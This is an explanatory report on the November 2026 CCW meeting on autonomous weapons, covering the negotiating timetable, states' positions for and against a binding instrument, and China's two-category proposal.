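The 128 states parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries had already jointly called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, by the end of 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, which he presents as evidence of broad support for international controls.

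The conference kept Schialer's timetable but did not commit to his protocol. Jurist reports that it told the experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding until they had finished. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes this weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Under the consensus rule, any of them could have blocked a treaty mandate.

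Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The experts now have to write an instrument, not just list what one might contain, but delegations will be drafting it without knowing whether it will be legally binding. A government that expects a voluntary code may accept a strict clause on recall, then demand its removal once others propose to make the instrument binding.

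### For and against binding rules

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports broad support for a treaty, although Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led these states at the conference.

Governments that favor a treaty argue mainly that the existing laws of war were not made for automated targeting decisions. Austria fears that without a treaty, each country will interpret the law in its own way and so undermine it. New Zealand says that a treaty would be durable and set common standards. Several of these governments also argue that ten years of discussion is enough. Panama suggested that if the experts were only going to repeat themselves, they should meet for no more than five days.

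The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. It would let autonomous weapons target only those objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely than a bus to become civilian while a munition is searching for it. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it may be full of schoolchildren in the afternoon.

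That second restriction would make the weapon's attacks much easier to predict without requiring a radio link, so armies that face jamming could accept it more easily than a duty to supervise every attack. It would not remove the risk to people standing beside a targeted tank, so the commander would still have to consider them before launch.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its delegates told the September meeting that governments still need to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, and suggested expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These could help, especially with reviewing modified weapons, which few armies have much experience doing. But a state that is careless with its weapons can decline to share information about its practice.

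Russia sees no convincing argument for any new restriction. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but it wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, so nearly anything could qualify. For example, the operators of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly chosen its destination and the type of object it would look for, and Russia could call that control.

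Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus with a long list of reservations, which the United Nations transcript records. It said that:

- the report creates no new legal duties and should not become the basis for a treaty
- references to control do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use
- the word "must" reflects only duties a state already has, and Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I
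- nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data.

Turkey's point about constant control is reasonable, since hardly anyone asks for it. The last point matters more for the future because inspectors who are not allowed to see the code would have to rely on other evidence, such as sealed records of each attack.

Singapore made the most practical case against hurrying. Its delegate called a binding instrument the gold standard, but said it would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join. The history of landmines suggests that this is only partly true. In 1997 supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines agreed on a treaty outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China, and most countries have since joined it. The treaty made the mines harder to sell and to defend in public, but it did not stop Russia from laying them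 in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons may also be more useful to a modern army than mines are.

### China's two categories

China told the September meeting only that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. It was more specific in a working paper it submitted to the experts in 2022, which proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always remains under human control, and people can suspend it at any time.

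The ban appears to require all five features at once, so it would cover very few weapons, perhaps none that exist. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. Adding a working off switch or preventing the software from changing would be enough to exempt a weapon from the ban. This allows China to support a prohibition without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

China's standard for acceptable weapons is stricter on timely command than anything in the rolling text. It requires that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time", which a self-destruct timer would not allow. A radar-hunting munition with fixed software and no radio would be neither acceptable nor banned under China's proposal, because nobody can suspend it but the ban would not apply to a weapon that does not learn. If the experts take up the proposal in 2027, they will have to decide how to treat weapons that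 fit neither category, which include some of the autonomous weapons that armies already use.
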